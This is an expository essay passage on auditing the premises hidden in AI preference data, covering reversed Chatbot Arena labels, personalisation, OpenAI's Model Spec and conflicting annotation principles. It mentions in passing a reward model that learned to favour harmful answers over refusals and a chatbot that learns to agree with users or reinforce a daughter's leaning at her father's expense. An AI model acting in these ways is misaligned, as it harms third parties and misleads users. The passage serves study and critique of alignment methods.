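Voters in Chatbot Arena often preferred a harmful answer to a proper refusal. Movva and colleagues used the feature they had found for refusals to find the pairs that showed this preference most strongly. They reversed the label on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small Llama reward model on the result. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the model trained on the original labels chose the right response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised accuracy to 46.2%. Accuracy on maths, instruction following and the benchmark's other subjects stayed within the original model's margin of error.

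The corrected model was still wrong more than half the time. This may be partly because voters also favoured sexual content, a preference that was just as strong after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Those pairs made up 8.8% of the dataset, while the refusal feature was active in 16%, so in at least 45% of the pairs where the feature was active, neither response openly refused. Reversing every pair where it was active would overturn many votes that had little to do with refusals, so it makes sense for a developer to reverse only the strongest cases, after reading them. The developer should also test the new reward model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, in case it has learned to favour refusing those too.

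Deleting the labels would be a milder correction than reversing them. Suppose voters chose the harmful response in 90 of 100 similar pairs. Deleting 50 of those votes leaves 40 for the harmful response and 10 for refusal, so the reward model still learns to favour harm. Reversing 50 gives 40 against 60, and the model learns to favour refusal. But a reversed label is a false record, because the voter chose the other response. A developer who reverses labels should keep the original votes and mark the new ones as its own, or pay new annotators to judge the pairs under a safety instruction.

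The same correction changes which models appear to be best. Chatbot Arena ranks models using Elo, a rating system from chess. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models' scores changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%. A company whose model refuses more often than its rivals' would benefit from this correction, so it shouldn't be the only party to approve it for a public ranking.

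In the experiment, the researchers authorised the reversal themselves. Few people would object, because those who might be hurt by the harmful content had no vote. Visitors to a voting site have no authority to set safety policy, and their votes on their own requests are poor evidence of what that policy should be.

But the method works whether or not the premise is harmful. A developer could use it to reverse votes about independence and duty, or about abortion, and if accuracy on other subjects again stayed the same, standard benchmarks would show nothing unusual. That is a good reason to decide in advance who may order a correction, and to publish every correction made.

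Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving some groups special influence. Copyright holders might be able to veto a model that copies their work, and the people most exposed to a harm might judge what counts as harmful, partly because they often know more about it. For the care question, that would mean giving frail parents a say, since they have more at stake than the daughter or the annotators.

### Personalising low-risk preferences

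If a premise mainly affects the user, the developer can let it vary between users. A single default leaves many people with answers they wouldn't have chosen. In the five-country survey that accompanied Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found substantially more variation in people's preferences than in the responses of 21 leading models.

Movva and colleagues tested personalisation on the preference that differed most between annotators, which was for paragraphs or lists. They fitted a general model to the half of the annotators who had given the fewest labels. For each of the others, they estimated a personal slope from between one and 16 of her conversations, then predicted her choices in the rest. The estimate starts at the general slope and moves towards the person's own record as evidence accumulates. If the starting assumption is as wide as the real variation between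 people, her own record gets this weight:

weight = variance between people / (variance between people + squared standard error of her own slope)

In the full dataset, the average slope was −0.37, which favours lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between people. Suppose one annotator's choices suggest a slope of +0.5. If the standard error is 0.6, her slope gets 33% of the weight and the average gets the rest. The combined estimate is −0.08, which still slightly favours lists. If more conversations reduce the error to 0.3, her weight rises to 66% and the estimate to +0.21, so she gets paragraphs.

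With 16 conversations per person, adapting to each person's taste in layout raised prediction accuracy, measured by AUC, by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, the gain was larger if the researchers picked ones whose responses differed most in layout. The improvement is small partly because most annotators already share the majority's taste, and partly because layout decides only some choices. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that methods that adapt to everything a person does might predict better.

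They limited personalisation to layout for two reasons. A system that adapts to what people choose can move away from what they say they want, and one that adapts to their politics can leave them in an echo chamber. The care example suggests a third reason. If a chatbot learned that the daughter leans towards leaving her father at home, it could keep telling her that this is right, and he would be the one to suffer if it was wrong. When a system guesses wrongly about layout, the user gets an unwanted list, which she can see and complain about.

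The developer also judges what counts as low-risk. For example, a model that learns how much warmth each user likes, which looks like a matter of style, might also learn which users like it to agree with them.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its written rules, the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may infer a user's preferences for tone and style from context, but may depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when the user explicitly asks. A developer could apply the same rule to recovered premises by inferring preferences about presentation and asking before changing anything that affects what the model recommends.

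### Keeping a premise and stating it openly

Some recovered premises are worth keeping. The votes against unrequested talk of sustainability may rest on the premise that an assistant shouldn't raise a cause the user didn't ask about. OpenAI has published a very similar premise in its Model Spec. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The Model Spec endorses an answer that helps with the plan and marks as a violation one that first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Many people would disagree, but because the premise is published, they can read it and argue with it.

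OpenAI says it writes such things down so that readers can tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a fault or a decision, staff in different departments can argue over the same words, and any change to the rules has to be explicit. The document separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and the companies that build on the model can change. Anyone at OpenAI may propose an amendment, and a group from many departments approves the final text.

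OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, because training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the opposite or generalise in unexpected ways. It has released test scenarios that measure how closely a model follows the document. An auditor who finds a premise in the Model Spec should therefore still check whether the model acts on it.

In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants agreed with the company's own constitution in some areas but not others. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on the public's version. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions than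 a model trained on the company's version and performed equally well on ordinary tasks. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the public's values caused the improvement, since two constitutions can also differ in wording and length.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that started from preferences. About 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries and a third of them in the United States, ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

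The 80% is hard to interpret because the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data and might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses without the document, as an auditor should test a judge without its list of principles.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. In Coyne's terms, it used the public's input as evidence but kept the authority to decide. It adopted a clarification about political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a proposal to permit erotica for consenting adults. The reviewers had reasons that participants' rankings couldn't capture, such as the risk of mass manipulation. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that a process with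 so many automated steps may not have enough legitimacy.

More participants wouldn't change that. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and found that 64% feared job losses. That is far more people than either exercise included, but a developer can't learn from their answers how to respond to the daughter. CoVal, an OpenAI dataset, is more useful to an auditor because participants wrote a rubric for each prompt, listing what a model should do and avoid. A rubric that includes "don't lecture the daughter" states a premise that a preference label would leave unstated, though the auditor should still test whether that premise predicts the participant's choices.

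### What written rules leave open

A written rule can bring a hidden premise into view, but annotators and AI judges still have to apply it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much this leaves to their discretion. They took 21 principles from Anthropic's public-input exercise, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", and had GPT-4o judge which response in a pair each principle favoured, if either. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

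- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

They applied this to two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. The principles alone couldn't determine the label for those pairs, or for pairs where no principle favoured either response.

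Adding principles to the list tends to leave fewer pairs uncovered but create more conflicts, and narrowing the principles tends to do the reverse. For the care question, a developer could settle the conflict between wishes and safety by adding that a lucid parent's wishes come first. The rule would then not cover a father who is lucid in the morning and confused by evening.

Even when the principles favoured the same response, annotators often chose the other one. The crowd workers behind HH-RLHF did so in 28.9% of these pairs, and the annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF did so in 14% to 20%, depending on the question they were answering. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which is too strong, because the annotators hadn't been given these principles and GPT-4o may have misread some pairs. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles' consensus less than 1% of the time, but largely because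 the consensus consisted of its own judgments. Annotators who reject the consensus may also be acting on a premise that isn't on the list, so these pairs are a good place for an auditor to look for missing premises.

When principles favour different responses in a pair, annotators' choices show which principles they put first. Buyl and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of responses, which gives each principle a score for how strongly annotators prioritise it.

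HH-RLHF's crowd workers gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful or obedient and to protecting free speech, though no principle took priority every time.

AI annotators had different priorities from human annotators. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generally ranked support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. The table shows how often each AI annotator ranked two principles in the opposite order from the human annotators of the same dataset. Random rankings would reverse about half of the pairs.

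| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model trained on the dataset | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a figure of 35% means that GPT-4o and the crowd workers ordered about 74 pairs differently. A developer who replaced the crowd workers with GPT-4o would change how the labels resolve conflicts between principles, even if the wording of the principles stayed the same. The figures have standard errors of roughly three to seven percentage points, and GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles affects all of them.

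These models date from 2024, and current ones probably apply a clear rule more reliably, but greater ability doesn't remove the discretion. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to apply the Model Spec in 2025 and still warned that the rankings would depend on which model interpreted it. In 2026 it added that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and supplements the rules with worked examples and lists of considerations for borderline cases.

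An audit of labels can also miss discretion that appears only when the model writes its own answers. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, notes that a dataset of fixed responses can't show how often a deployed model asks a clarifying question, refuses or hedges. Suppose 30% of a model's answers about frail parents are questions to the user, and the audited pairs contain none. Even if the other 70% resemble the audited responses, the audit could misstate the model's error rate by up to 30 percentage points, depending on how good those questions are. The auditor should also sample the model's own answers.

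Written rules remove some hidden premises, such as those about whether to lecture a tobacco entrepreneur. Other premises remain in how the rules are interpreted, where they are as hard to see as they were in the labels unless someone records how each conflict was resolved.

### A record to publish

Buyl and colleagues want datasets to document discretionary decisions and the reasons for them, and Razeghi compares such a log to a judge's written opinion. The record for a recovered premise can be short. The evidence in the first two columns below comes from Movva and colleagues, and the rest is invented.

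| | Refusals | Layout | Frail parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A good answer complies, even with a harmful request | A good answer uses lists | A lucid parent's wish to stay at home outweighs his children's duty to protect him |
| Evidence | In Chatbot Arena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points | In Community Alignment lists usually win, but about 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs | In matched pairs 60% favoured his wishes, and most annotators gave the same answer a month later |
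| Affected groups | People the content could hurt, who had no vote | The user | Parents and carers, who were rare among the annotators |
| Decision | Correct: reverse the 1,000 strongest cases after reading them, and keep the original votes | Personalise, with a setting that lets the user choose | Keep as a published default: explain the risks, ask what he wants, and give his wishes priority |
| Who decided | Head of safety policy, with two outside reviewers | Product team | Model behaviour team, after advice from a panel of parents and carers, two of whom objected |

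The last row should name a role that outsiders can write to and include any objections. Each entry needs a date and a condition for reopening it. The entry on frail parents, for example, might be reopened if the base model changes, or if a sample of the deployed model's answers includes some that recommend staying at home without asking what the father wants.
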